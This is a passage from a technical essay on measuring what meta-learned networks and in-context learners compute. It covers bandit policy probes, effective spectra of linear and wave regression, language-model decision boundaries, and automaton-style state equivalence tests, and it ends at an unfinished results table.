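The sorted curves are better in this respect, because contexts that were helped would move towards first place and contexts that were hurt towards fifth, widening the gap between them. That makes the small difference between 4.3 and 3.9 more informative. But the forked copies allow a more direct test. After each real step, one can check whether the rows for the four contexts that did not appear have changed since the previous step. If the network keeps its contexts separate, a reward in context 2 should leave the row for context 5 unchanged. Rabinowitz doesn't report this comparison, but it would need no new measurements.

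### Choice is not belief

The probes record action probabilities, so *q* doesn't measure how sure the network is. A learner can be very unsure and still choose the same action every time.

The ideal learner's beliefs, which the first section worked out for one or two tries, follow a general formula. If an action $a$ has had $s_a$ rewards and $f_a$ failures in a context, then

$$P(a \text{ is correct}) = \frac{4^{\,s_a - f_a}}{\sum_b 4^{\,s_b - f_b}}$$

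After one rewarded try of action 4 in context 2, this gives action 4 a 0.5 probability of being correct and each of the others 0.125. A greedy learner, which always takes the action most likely to be correct, now picks action 4 with probability 1. *q* is then 1 if action 4 is correct and 0 if it isn't, so it doesn't reflect the 0.5 probability that the evidence supports.

Averaging over episodes recovers some of the lost information. Action 4 is correct in half the episodes with this history, so the greedy learner's average *q* is 0.5, the same as its belief. But the two match only because the learner is greedy. Another learner might hold the same beliefs and choose each action as often as it thinks the action is correct. Its average *q* would be 0.5² + 4 × 0.125², or about 0.31, so it would look slower in Rabinowitz's plots despite knowing just as much.

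The start of the episode is an even clearer case, because all five actions are equally good before any evidence. A network can try action 1 first in every context or choose at random, with the same expected reward. The first network's table is full of ones and zeros at step 1, even though it has no evidence yet. Mikulik and colleagues had the same difficulty comparing their networks with Bayes-optimal agents. They compared outputs directly in prediction tasks, where the output is a statement of belief, but compared rewards in bandit tasks because several different policies can be optimal.

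### Exploration and the end of the episode

A low *q* can also result from a good policy. In some tasks, the best action is sometimes one that gives little reward but a lot of information, such as choosing the informative arm in Wang and colleagues' task. Someone who probed a network at that point would find a low probability for the arm with the highest reward and might conclude that the network hadn't learned yet.

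Rabinowitz's task gives less reason to explore in this sense. Suppose again that action 4 has earned one reward in context 2, and that context 2 will come up twice more. Choosing action 4 again brings an expected reward of 0.5, against 0.275 for any other action. Exploring would lower the expected reward on this visit without raising it on the last one, because the ideal learner's expected chance of choosing correctly on the last visit is 0.5 either way. A trained network may not follow this policy strictly, since REINFORCE depends on random choices and some randomness may remain after training. A *q* of 0.7 could therefore mean either real uncertainty or a settled preference with some added noise.

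The number of steps left matters too. Information becomes less useful as the episode nears its end, and on the last step it has no use. In a task where exploration helps, an optimal learner will therefore change its choices late in the episode even if no new evidence arrives. An LSTM trained on episodes of fixed length can learn to count the steps, so a late rise in *q* might mean that it is exploring less, not that it has learned more. One could check this on contexts that haven't come up for a while, since their rows should stay the same if only evidence changes them.

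The disagreement over episode length affects how to read the end of the curves. If the networks trained on 125-step episodes and Rabinowitz plotted the first 100 steps, the curves stop well before any end-of-episode effect. If both numbers were 100, the last part of the curves could include one. The ratio of 4.3 is probably little affected, since most contexts will have had several visits long before step 100.

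### Every network makes its own history

The log that a network learns from depends partly on the network's own choices. Two networks can start with the same task and the same order of contexts, make different first choices, and have quite different evidence ten steps later. One network may have a lower *q* than the other because it used its evidence poorly, because it used its evidence perfectly but had less of it, or because it was unlucky.

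Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal states of their bandit networks with those of the Bayes-optimal agents. They let the trained network play, recorded its actions and rewards, and fed that record to the optimal agent. Both then had the same evidence, so any remaining difference had to come from how they processed it.

The same control would take little computation for the five-context bandit, because the formula above uses only counts. It gives the ideal belief for all five contexts at every step of a recorded episode. The value of *q* could be the same whether the network was unlucky or had mixed up its contexts. The network was unlucky if its row for context 5 favours the action with the best record so far and that action turns out to be wrong. If the row instead favours an action that has done well only in context 2, the network has mixed up its contexts.

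Rabinowitz was right, though, to let each network generate its own history, given the question he set out to answer. In Schaul and colleagues' account, a weak policy does harm because it collects poor data. Giving every network the same history would break that link and so remove the effect he was looking for. Shared histories can still help to find the cause of the effect.

### Later work

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web, beginning with 2025 and 2026, found no replication of the bandit measurement and no later paper that reuses it. The result still rests on one paper, one architecture and one size of task. Other researchers cite the paper for different reasons. For example, *Meta-learned models of cognition*, which proposes meta-learning as a tool for psychology, cites it with two other papers to support the general point that meta-learning can produce Bayes-optimal learning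 algorithms. The recent experiment on the most similar subject, *Learning to Learn in Two Armed Bandit Tasks* (2026), trains recurrent networks on bandits whose two reward probabilities are correlated and tries to characterise the fast learning procedure that emerges in them.

Ray interference itself has received more follow-up work, mostly in the training of large language models, where separate problems take the place of contexts. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 256 hard mathematics problems that it almost never solved, with or without 256 easier ones. Adding the easier problems sped up early gains on the hard set, but the model ended up solving fewer hard problems than when it trained on those alone. They then repeated the experiment with one easy problem and one hard one. When the two were unrelated, the model quickly mastered the easy problem and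 stalled on the hard one. The hard-only runs are important because a model can also stall without interference, since the training algorithm makes no update for a problem when every attempt at it fails.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) used a method closer to Rabinowitz's in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. They collected four answers to each training problem from the original model. During training, they measured how each update changed the probability of answers to problems outside the current batch. Correct answers to those problems became less and less likely. Average accuracy rose, but after about 300 steps the model solved fewer test problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. This is the language-model version of tracking every row of the ordinary learner's table. It needs no forks, because testing the model doesn't change its weights.

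One remedy is to give more weight to the problems that lag behind, which training for pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, does automatically. It multiplies a problem's update by *k*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1), where *p* is the current success rate. With *k* = 8, a problem at 10% gets a weight of 3.8 and one at 80% gets 0.0001. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) proved that when the lagging problems conflict with the others, this weighting can raise pass@*k* while lowering the average success rate of a single attempt.

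Training on a model's own output isn't always worse, however. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports that language models trained with reinforcement learning show significantly less interference between tasks than models fine-tuned on fixed examples. It attributes this partly to on-policy data, which is closer to what the model already produces and so leads to smaller updates. This is compatible with Schaul and colleagues' analysis, because on-policy data can make updates smaller and still include too few successes on the model's weakest tasks for it to learn from. Their supervised learner had just as much conflict between contexts as the reinforcement learner, and it escaped the plateaus only because it never ran short of useful examples.

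All four of these language-model papers study changes to the weights, which corresponds to Rabinowitz's ordinary learner. *When Context Sticks* (2026) tests for interference when a model learns without changing its weights. The model sees examples from one function, such as a linear one, then examples from a quadratic function, and must predict the quadratic function's value at a new input. The number of examples before and after the switch varies from 0 to 20, with 1,000 trials for each combination. The trials with no linear examples serve as the baseline, much as the separate networks do in the bandit experiment.

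## Estimating a whole function from sampled probes

When the input is a number or a list of numbers instead of one of five contexts, the probes cover only a sample of the possible inputs. To fill in the rest, the experimenter fits a matrix or a curve to the copies' answers, which requires an assumption about the function's shape. Rabinowitz did this in two regression experiments, one with a linear target and one with a target that was a sum of waves.

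In both tasks the network receives an input $x_t$ and has to predict $y_t$. The correct answer arrives one step late, together with the next input. The network's effective function at step $t$ is the input-output rule it would apply at that step:

$$\hat g_t(x) = f\big((x, y_{t-1}),\, s_{t-1}\big)$$

Only $x$ changes from probe to probe.

### Splitting a matrix into modes

The linear task is $y = Wx$ plus a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The matrix $W$ turns a list of two numbers into another list of two, or five into five in a larger version. Andrew Saxe and colleagues had shown in 2013 that ordinary multi-layer networks learn such a matrix piece by piece. The pieces are its singular modes. Take this matrix:

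$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $W$ doubles any input whose two numbers are equal, so (1, 1) becomes (2, 2). If the numbers are opposite, it shrinks them to a fifth, so (1, −1) becomes (0.2, −0.2). Every other input is a sum of one input of each kind, so these two rules describe $W$ completely. Each rule is a singular mode, and its factor, 2 or 0.2, is its singular value. Here each mode's output pattern is the same as its input pattern, but in general the two can differ. The usual notation is $W = USV^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are the input patterns, the columns of $U$ are the output patterns, and $S$ holds the singular values.

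Two networks can have the same prediction error and have learned quite different parts of $W$. Suppose network A has learned the large mode perfectly and the small one not at all, while network B has learned 90% of each:

$$\hat W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat W_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.81 \\ 0.81 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the inputs are independent and have variance 1, the expected squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 for A and 0.2² + 0.02² = 0.0404 for B, so a plot of the error would hardly distinguish A from B.

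Rabinowitz therefore measured how much of each mode was present in the network's effective matrix $\hat W_t$:

$$\hat s_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(U^\top \hat W_t V\big)$$

He calls this list of numbers the effective spectrum. Dividing each number by the corresponding true singular value gives the share of that mode the network has learned. The shares are 1 and 0 for network A, and 0.9 and 0.9 for network B.

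### Small modes at the speed of large ones

Rabinowitz could compute the ordinary learner's effective matrix by multiplying the two weight matrices of its two-layer linear network, but he had to estimate the meta-learner's from probes. He trained LSTMs on 80 million 20-step episodes, each with a new random matrix. At every step of a test episode, he gave the network 100 random inputs, each following the same earlier observations, and used least squares to find the matrix that best reproduced its predictions.

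He averaged the spectra over 100 episodes and repeated the measurement with 10 independently trained networks. The test matrices had the same singular values but different patterns, so averaging the matrices themselves would have mixed unrelated directions. Averaging the spectra avoids this because each one uses the $U$ and $V$ of its own episode.

Making a mode's singular value 50 times smaller increased the time to learn it by a factor of about 9 for the ordinary learner and 1.05 for the meta-learner. The meta-learner needed roughly a thousand times fewer steps overall.

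The ordinary learner learns modes with larger singular values first because it has two layers. A mode's strength in the network is the product of first-layer and second-layer weights, and the training signal for each layer is multiplied by the weights in the other. If both start small, the mode's strength $\hat s$ grows at a rate proportional to $\hat s(s - \hat s)$, where $s$ is the target. Early growth is exponential, at a speed proportional to $s$, so a mode with a fiftieth of the singular value should take about 50 times as long. The measured factor was only 9, probably because the starting weights were not small compared with that singular value.

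A Bayes-optimal learner has no reason to prefer large modes. Its estimate after $t$ examples is

$$\bar W_t = (X_t^\top X_t + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X_t^\top Y_t$$

where the rows of $X_t$ and $Y_t$ are the inputs and answers so far and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. (With this layout, the formula gives $W$ with its rows and columns swapped.) The noise is tiny, so after one example of the two-number task, the learner knows almost exactly what $W$ does along the direction of that input and nothing about the other direction. The input's direction is random, so on average the learner has half of each mode, whatever the singular values. After two examples it has nearly all of both. Rabinowitz ran this calculation on the five-number task and found that all the modes rose together, as they did in the trained LSTMs.

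He also checked whether the LSTM architecture was responsible. An LSTM trained on the same matrix in every episode learned the large modes first, like the other ordinary learners. The even pace therefore comes from training on many tasks. It also takes time to develop. Early in outer training, the meta-learners were better at the small modes than at the large ones, unlike ordinary learners.

### A curve made of five waves

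The second experiment used functions of a single number $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5:

$$g(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \sin(2\pi k x + \phi_k)$$

Component $k$ completes $k$ cycles over the interval. The random phases $\phi_k$ shift the waves left or right and define the task. Two groups reported in 2018 that ordinary networks learn the slow components of such a function before the fast ones.

Rabinowitz trained the LSTMs on 800 million episodes of 40 steps. This time he spaced the probes evenly, with 40 across the interval, because a Fourier transform can then split the answers into components. For each component he compared the network's complex coefficient $\hat c_k$, which encodes both height and phase, with the true one $c_k$:

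$$q_k(t) = \frac{\mathrm{Re}\big(\hat c_k(t)\, c_k^*\big)}{|c_k|^2}$$

This measure equals 1 when both height and phase are right. A wave with half the correct height gives 0.5, but so does a wave with the correct height that is 60 degrees out of phase. Rabinowitz got similar results when he ignored the phase, so phase errors probably don't explain the pattern.

The averages cover 2,000 episodes for each of five networks. The ordinary learner took 6.4 times as long to learn the fifth component as the first, and the meta-learner took 1.5 times as long. Rabinowitz had stopped outer training before it converged, and the faster components often didn't reach their full height within an episode. When he measured each component against the level it eventually reached, the meta-learner's ratio fell to 1.2. This corrects the timing for the shortfall, but the network still learned those components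 less completely.

For the Bayes-optimal comparison, he divided each of the five phases into 16 bins, which gives 16⁵, or about a million, candidate functions. A Bayesian learner working with these candidates also picked up all five components together. Both experiments compare the shapes of average learning curves, so they don't show that an LSTM and the Bayesian learner make the same predictions in any particular episode.

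### Tasks outside the training distribution

The meta-learners were less reliable on tasks unlike those in training. In the linear experiment, Rabinowitz tested singular values above the 95th percentile of the training distribution. The larger the value, the smaller the share of the mode the network learned. Training on matrices ten times as large raised the point where this shortfall began roughly in proportion. Values smaller than those in training did not cause this problem.

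The Bayesian formula has no such limit, because its estimate doubles when every answer in $Y_t$ doubles. Apart from noise, the learner recovers the same fraction of a mode whatever the mode's size. The failure must therefore come from the trained network and not from correct reasoning about the training distribution. Rabinowitz suggests that the LSTM may saturate. Its units have bounded outputs, so its predictions can flatten out when the targets are too large.

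The wave networks failed more abruptly. Rabinowitz trained some of them on functions containing only components 3, 4 and 5, and they did not fit components outside this band at all. (A figure caption gives the band as 3 to 6, but the text and the formula in it give 3 to 5.) In this case a Bayes-optimal learner with the same training distribution would fail too, because it gives zero probability to every function with a slow component, and evidence cannot raise a probability from zero.

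### What a linear fit hides

The least-squares fit returns a matrix even if the network's effective function isn't linear. One can write the network's answer as

$$\hat g_t(x) = \hat W_t x + r_t(x)$$

where $r_t(x)$ is the residual, the part that the best-fitting matrix misses. In many experiments a residual is partly measurement noise, but the forked copies are deterministic, so here it can only come from a curve or a constant offset in the network's responses. If the function were exactly linear, five suitable probes would determine a five-by-five matrix and the other 95 would fall exactly on the fit.

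For example, suppose the true rule is $y = 3x$ and the network saturates, following the rule for inputs between −1 and 1 but never outputting anything above 3 or below −3. With normally distributed probes, the fitted slope is the function's average slope, which is 3 times the probability that $x$ lies between −1 and 1, or about 2.05. A network that multiplied every input by 2.05 would get the same score, 68% of the mode, even though it underestimates the rule everywhere, while the first network has learned the rule but can't produce large answers. The residual distinguishes them because it makes up about 10% of the first network's output variance and none of the second's.

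Rabinowitz suspects this kind of flattening in the failures on large singular values. He doesn't report the residual of his fits, so we can't tell from the spectra alone which of the two kinds of network he had, but the probe answers would be enough to find out.

Some errors barely affect the fitted matrix. If the network added $x_1^2$ to its answer, its predictions would be wrong, but the effective spectrum would still look perfect, because the square is uncorrelated with the input when inputs are symmetric around zero.

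The spectrum can also miss errors within the linear part, because it keeps only the diagonal of $M = U^\top \hat W_t V$. An off-diagonal entry means that the network turns the input pattern of one mode into the output pattern of another. Rabinowitz says that he ignored these entries. For inputs with the distribution he used, all the errors add up neatly:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g_t(x) - Wx \rVert^2 = \sum_k (M_{kk} - s_k)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij}^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r_t(x) \rVert^2$$

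The left side is the prediction error, excluding noise in the targets. The effective spectrum determines only the first sum on the right. Once a network predicts well, all three terms must be small, so the spectrum can't leave out much error. The other two terms could be larger early in an episode or on unfamiliar tasks, and plotting them would require no further probes.

The wave experiment has a different limitation. A Fourier transform of 40 answers gives 40 numbers that reproduce the answers exactly, so it never leaves a residual. Ten of them describe components 1 to 5, and any unwanted shape shows up in the other 30. But 40 probes can't distinguish a wave with 35 cycles from one with five, because the two can pass through the same points. A second set of probes, halfway between the first, would distinguish them.

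### Fixed examples and a changing query

Transformers can also learn a task from examples in their prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. An experimenter forks the model after the examples by keeping them fixed and changing only the final question, or query.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) used almost the same procedure as Rabinowitz, whose paper they don't cite. They trained transformers on random linear functions of eight numbers. They held a set of examples fixed, varied the query, and fitted weights to the predictions by least squares. They call these the model's implicit linear weights and point out that if the predictor isn't linear, the weights describe only its closest linear approximation.

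To guard against this, they also compared the predictions themselves with those of standard methods. This comparison needs no fit, so it would reveal a curve that the weights missed. By both measures, a 16-layer model was very close to ordinary least squares, with a normalised squared difference below 0.01. It was much further from nearest neighbours and from a single step of gradient descent.

The most informative cases had fewer than eight examples, too few to determine the weights. Many different weight lists fit these examples perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the list with the smallest weights. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the answers, the predictions instead matched ridge regression, which pulls the weights towards zero. At each noise level, the best match used the Bayes-optimal strength of pull. Among smaller models, those with a single layer were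 closest to one step of gradient descent, though not very close, and those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression even without noise.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, replaced the sample of queries with a derivative. They kept the examples fixed and calculated how much the prediction would change for a tiny change in each number of the query. In their simplest model, one layer of linear attention, the prediction is linear in the query, so this derivative gives the whole effective function without any fitting. Over 10,000 test tasks, it was almost identical to the derivative of a linear model trained by one step of gradient descent. Models with more layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, but a modified version of gradient descent, which also transforms the inputs at each step, matched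 them well.

For a nonlinear function, the derivative describes the function only near one query. In the saturation example, it would be 3 at $x = 0$ and 0 at $x = 2$, while Rabinowitz's method would give 2.05. When von Oswald and colleagues turned to sine waves, they noted that the prediction and its derivative were now only the first two terms of a Taylor approximation. They also recognised that two different algorithms could produce the same linear model. As a further check, they averaged the trained layer's weights with weights they had constructed by hand for gradient descent, and the mixture performed just as well.

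### Telling algorithms apart by their intermediate answers

Even knowing a model's final prediction for every input may not show how the model computed those predictions. For example, gradient descent reaches the least-squares solution if run for long enough, but so do faster methods, so distinguishing between them requires their intermediate predictions.

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) froze a 12-layer transformer and trained a new linear readout on each layer, so that every layer gave its own prediction. Their main comparison used the prediction errors. In a second comparison, they held a sequence of examples fixed, drew many random queries, and fitted weights to the predictions. Each input had 20 numbers, and each sequence had up to 40 examples.

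They compared the layers with successive steps of gradient descent and Newton's method. Newton's method is second-order, so it uses how the slope of the error changes as well as the slope itself. Near the solution, it roughly squares a small error at each step, from 0.01 to 0.0001 to 0.00000001, while gradient descent only multiplies the error by a constant factor. From about the third layer to the ninth, each layer of the transformer made about as much progress as three Newton steps. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match the later layers. The fitted weights showed the same trends as the errors.

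The gap was clearest on inputs that varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still matched Newton's method after 21 steps, as it had with evenly spread inputs. Fu and colleagues conclude that the model uses some second-order method, but not necessarily Newton's, because a related method called BFGS fit about as well. The contrast with gradient descent has since become less sharp, because a revised version of their paper mentions a 2024 finding that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and reach the same speed.

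Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM on the same task, and it did much worse than the transformer. Its error was similar to Newton's method after only five steps, and it reproduced recent examples better than older ones. Rabinowitz's tasks were smaller, which may explain why his results seem to differ. To calculate the exact least-squares answer as examples arrive, a network has to keep $X^\top X$ and $X^\top Y$. That takes 40 numbers for Rabinowitz's five-number task, well within the 128 that his LSTMs carried, and 230 for Fu and colleagues' task. Fu and colleagues also suspect that the LSTM did worse because of limited memory, since a transformer can look back at every example.

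Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, proved that transformers can approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. *Learning without training* (2025) expresses the prompt's effect as a change to one layer's weights, with a small update for each token. In the simplified case of linear attention, those updates follow the gradient of a least-squares error. An exact match of this kind appears unachievable for nonlinear models in general.

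### Mapping a language model's decisions

The transformers described so far learned only regression. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested general language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Their prompt listed points in a plane as pairs of numbers, each labeled "Foo" or "Bar", followed by a new point for the model to label. They kept the labeled points fixed and moved the new point over a 50-by-50 grid, so each map of the model's labels took 2,500 queries.

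They plotted the answers directly, so they didn't have to assume a shape for the function. The maps were ragged, and even when a straight line separated the two labels, the models produced scattered patches of one label inside the other's region. Neither more examples nor larger models removed the patches, though more examples raised accuracy on test points. As with networks A and B, you could learn little about the function from a single accuracy figure.

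The maps also changed with details that shouldn't matter. Reordering the same 32 examples or swapping the label names moved the boundaries. Storing the weights of Llama 2 7B with 4 bits instead of 8 flipped answers where the two labels were about equally likely. Zhao and colleagues could read the probabilities behind each answer for the open models, but they used only the generated label for GPT-4o, so a patch on its map could mean that one label was much more likely or that the two were nearly tied.

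Zhao and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on classification tasks can produce smooth decision boundaries, and that fine-tuning Llama models on such tasks makes their boundaries smoother too. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B only on tasks with straight boundaries also helped on tasks with curved boundaries and on tasks with three or four labels. As in Rabinowitz's experiments, the function a model forms from its examples depends heavily on the tasks it trained on.

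The way numbers are written as text may be part of the problem. For example, 39 and 40 are adjacent on the grid but share no digits. *Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) compared the decision boundaries of a fine-tuned language model with those of standard methods. The language model's boundary was again uneven, somewhat like that of a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the paper suggests the text format as a cause. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning the layers that read the input smoothed the boundary more than fine-tuning the final layer.

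A full grid is practical only for very few inputs. At 50 values per input, a task with five inputs would need 312.5 million queries. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) proposes a way to approximate a language model's decision boundary, because constructing the full boundary takes too much computation.

### Recent tests of curves and policies

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, returned to continuous functions with newer models, mainly Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They drew random functions from Gaussian processes, probability distributions over functions whose smoothness can be adjusted. They gave the models 0 to 49 examples of a function and had them predict its value at one new point. With more examples, the models' errors generally approached those of the matching statistical method, and they stayed well below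 the error expected from copying the nearest example.

This experiment varies the number of examples, the type of function and the size of the model, but it doesn't vary the query while keeping the examples fixed. To estimate the smoothness implied by the models' predictions, Akata and colleagues instead calculated how probable those predictions would be under different degrees of smoothness. The predictions fit best with rough, jagged functions. However, a distribution over rough functions allows a wider range of values at each point, which makes almost any prediction look fairly probable. Even predictions from a statistical model that assumed smooth functions appeared to fit rough ones best. After a correction, the language models' predictions fit better with smoother functions in some cases. It would be more direct to give separate copies of the model the same 49 examples, query them at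 many closely spaced points, and check whether the answers form a smooth curve.

For policies, the closest transformer counterpart to Rabinowitz's method is in *From Memories to Maps*, where Fang and Rajan trained a small transformer to find rewards in mazes. The model receives a fixed record of someone else's exploration, followed by a query giving its current position, and outputs an action. Changing only the query gives its policy at any position in the maze. In the simpler of two kinds of maze, a five-by-five grid, the record sometimes contained only a roundabout route to the reward. The model still took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a chance policy.

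The other kind of maze branches like a family tree and has 127 positions. Moving down a branch is the best action at only six of them, and the model has a strong bias towards moving back up. A policy that always moved up would choose the best action at about 94% of positions but would never reach the reward from the root. Probing 20 random positions would miss all six critical ones about 35% of the time.

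## What a one-step probe cannot distinguish

An effective policy describes only the network's next action, even if it has a row for every context. Two hidden states can produce the same effective policy and still lead to different behaviour later, because the hidden state also determines how the network will respond to new evidence.

### Two predictors of one coin

The coin from the first section is the simplest example. A Bayes-optimal predictor that initially considers every bias equally likely starts with the belief Beta(1, 1). Beta(α, β) is a distribution over possible biases, under which the next toss lands heads with probability α/(α + β). Each head adds 1 to α, and each tail adds 1 to β.

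Like this predictor, one at Beta(10,10) gives heads a probability of 0.5, but it puts much more weight on nearly fair coins than on strongly biased ones. After one head, this predictor's probability of heads rises to 2/3 (0.667), while the Beta(10,10) predictor's rises only to 11/21 (0.524).

These could even be the same predictor at two moments. If it starts at Beta(1,1), it will be at Beta(10,10) after nine heads and nine tails. Probes before the first and nineteenth tosses would return the same number, although the predictor has learned a lot in between.

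If the current prediction is $p$ and $n = \alpha + \beta$, one head raises the prediction by

$$\frac{1-p}{n+1}$$

The probe reveals $p$ but not $n$, and $n$ determines how fast the predictor will change its mind.

The same thing can happen with actions. Suppose a greedy learner in the five-context bandit has tried only action 4 in context 2. Its row for context 2 gives action 4 a probability of 1 whether that action has earned one reward or three. After two failures, the learner with one reward switches to another action, while the learner with three rewards stays with action 4.

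### When two states are equivalent

Two hidden states $s$ and $s'$ are equivalent only if no sequence of future inputs separates them. For every length $k$ and every sequence $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the last output must be the same:

$$f\big(x_k,\ \hat g(s, x_1 \dots x_{k-1})\big) = f\big(x_k,\ \hat g(s', x_1 \dots x_{k-1})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the output function, as before, and $\hat g$ applies the state update $g$ to each input in turn. When $k = 1$, $\hat g$ leaves the state unchanged. Sampling actions at random causes no difficulty, since each action is part of the network's next input. The effective policy tests this equation only for $k = 1$, and only for inputs that contain the actual previous action and reward.

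Automata theory has used this criterion since the 1950s, when John Myhill and Anil Nerode applied it to strings of symbols. They counted two beginnings of a string as equivalent if every continuation makes both strings acceptable or neither. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the idea with strings of 0s and 1s that are acceptable if they contain an even number of 1s. The beginnings 0110 and 11 are equivalent because both contain an even number of 1s. All beginnings fall into two classes, even and odd, so an automaton needs only two states to recognise these strings. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognise a set of strings exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class.

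Edward Moore proved in 1956 that in a machine with $n$ states, sequences of $n - 1$ inputs are long enough to separate any two states that aren't equivalent. This bound is too large to be useful for an LSTM whose state consists of 128 32-bit numbers, because it can have up to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ states.

A fixed episode length is a more useful limit. At the last step of an episode, the effective policy describes all of the network's remaining behaviour, because no later inputs can change it. One step earlier, probing with sequences of two inputs is enough. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) similarly treats two histories of an environment as equivalent if no agent with limited memory could tell them apart within a fixed number of steps.

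Exact equality is also too strict for networks that output probabilities. Predictors at Beta(10,10) and Beta(11,11) give 0.524 and 0.522 after a head, a difference few experimenters would care about. But matching within a tolerance doesn't divide the states into separate classes. With a tolerance of 0.003, Beta(10,10) matches Beta(11,11) and Beta(11,11) matches Beta(12,12), but Beta(10,10) doesn't match Beta(12,12).

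### The cost of looking further ahead

To find out how a network would learn from its next observation, the experimenter can give each copy a second input. In the five-context bandit, the first input can take only five values, because the previous action and reward are already fixed. The second input contains a new context, the action just taken and its reward, so it can take 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 values. Probing to depth two therefore takes 5 × 50 = 250 queries, depth three takes 12,500, and depth $d$ takes $5 \times 50^{d-1}$.

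Probing to depth two is worth the extra queries because it gives the table that the network would have after each of the 50 possible outcomes of the current step. It therefore shows directly whether a reward in context 2 would change the row for context 5. Over a 100-step episode this takes 25,000 queries, compared with 500 for the one-step procedure. Depth three takes 1.25 million, which is still feasible for a 64-unit LSTM, and depth five takes about three billion.

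Some differences appear only with longer input sequences. Two greedy learners can have tried only action 4 in context 2, one with three rewards and the other with five. If both stay with action 4 in a tie, their tables agree until later failures outnumber later rewards by four. The shortest sequence that separates them has five inputs and is one of 31 million of that length.

The experimenter can instead sample the tree of continuations. For example, they can let one copy continue the task, record its inputs, give the same inputs to a copy in the other state, and compare the outputs at every step. If 1,000 independent continuations show no difference, the experimenter can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of continuations sampled this way would show one.

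This kind of sample favours common sequences. If action 4 is correct, failures outnumber rewards by four at some point in at most one continuation in 256, so a sample of 100 would miss the difference between the two greedy learners more than two-thirds of the time. Missing it is harmless when predicting ordinary episodes, where the difference rarely appears, but matters more when testing how the network would respond to a change, such as the correct action switching halfway through an episode.

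### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, finds the separating sequences without growing the whole tree. It learns an unknown automaton by testing whether it accepts particular strings and recording the results in a table. Each row is a beginning that leads to some state, and each column is a continuation to try from there. The algorithm provisionally treats beginnings with identical rows as the same state. Once it has a consistent automaton, it submits that automaton to be checked. If the automaton is wrong, the algorithm receives a counterexample and uses it to add a column that separates states it had wrongly merged.

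In L*'s observation table, Rabinowitz's effective policy is a single row with five columns, one for each context. L* adds columns for longer input sequences only when necessary, so the number of queries grows polynomially with the number of states rather than exponentially with sequence length.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used trained recurrent networks to answer two kinds of question. To find out whether a network accepts a particular string, they ran the network on it. Checking whether a whole automaton matches the network is probably intractable, so they approximated the check by building a rough second automaton from groups of the network's hidden states. They then looked for strings on which the two automata disagreed and ran the network on those strings to see which automaton was wrong.

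They compared this guided search with random strings on two networks that had learned to recognise balanced parentheses. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. L* recovered the rule up to eight levels of nesting for both networks with the guided search, but only up to two levels for one and three for the other with random strings. The guided search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks wrongly accepted.

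Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored perfectly on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. L* never produced a good automaton for this network. When the search reached its 400-second limit, L* had proposed one with 134 states, which did little better than guessing on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

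The method needs yes-or-no answers, so one would have to round a bandit network's probabilities before using it. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extends the method from recurrent networks to transformers, where checking a whole automaton is still the hard part.

### Legal turns on an impossible map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) turns the Myhill–Nerode idea into a test for sequence models. It begins with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move unless the chosen column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, that column is full in fewer than 1% of positions, so the model would score almost perfectly on a test of whether its next move is legal, without tracking the board.

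Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers to predict the next turn from an origin, a destination and the preceding turns. One model trained on shortest paths, one on shortest paths through a map with randomly altered distances, and one on random walks.

They then ran two tests that cover more than the next turn. The compression test checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection with the same destination. The distinction test checked whether, after routes to different states, the model found the continuations that were legal from one but not from the other. The last column of the table gives the share of trips that stayed legal when they replaced a random 10% of the model's turns with other legal turns.

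| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Legal trips with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
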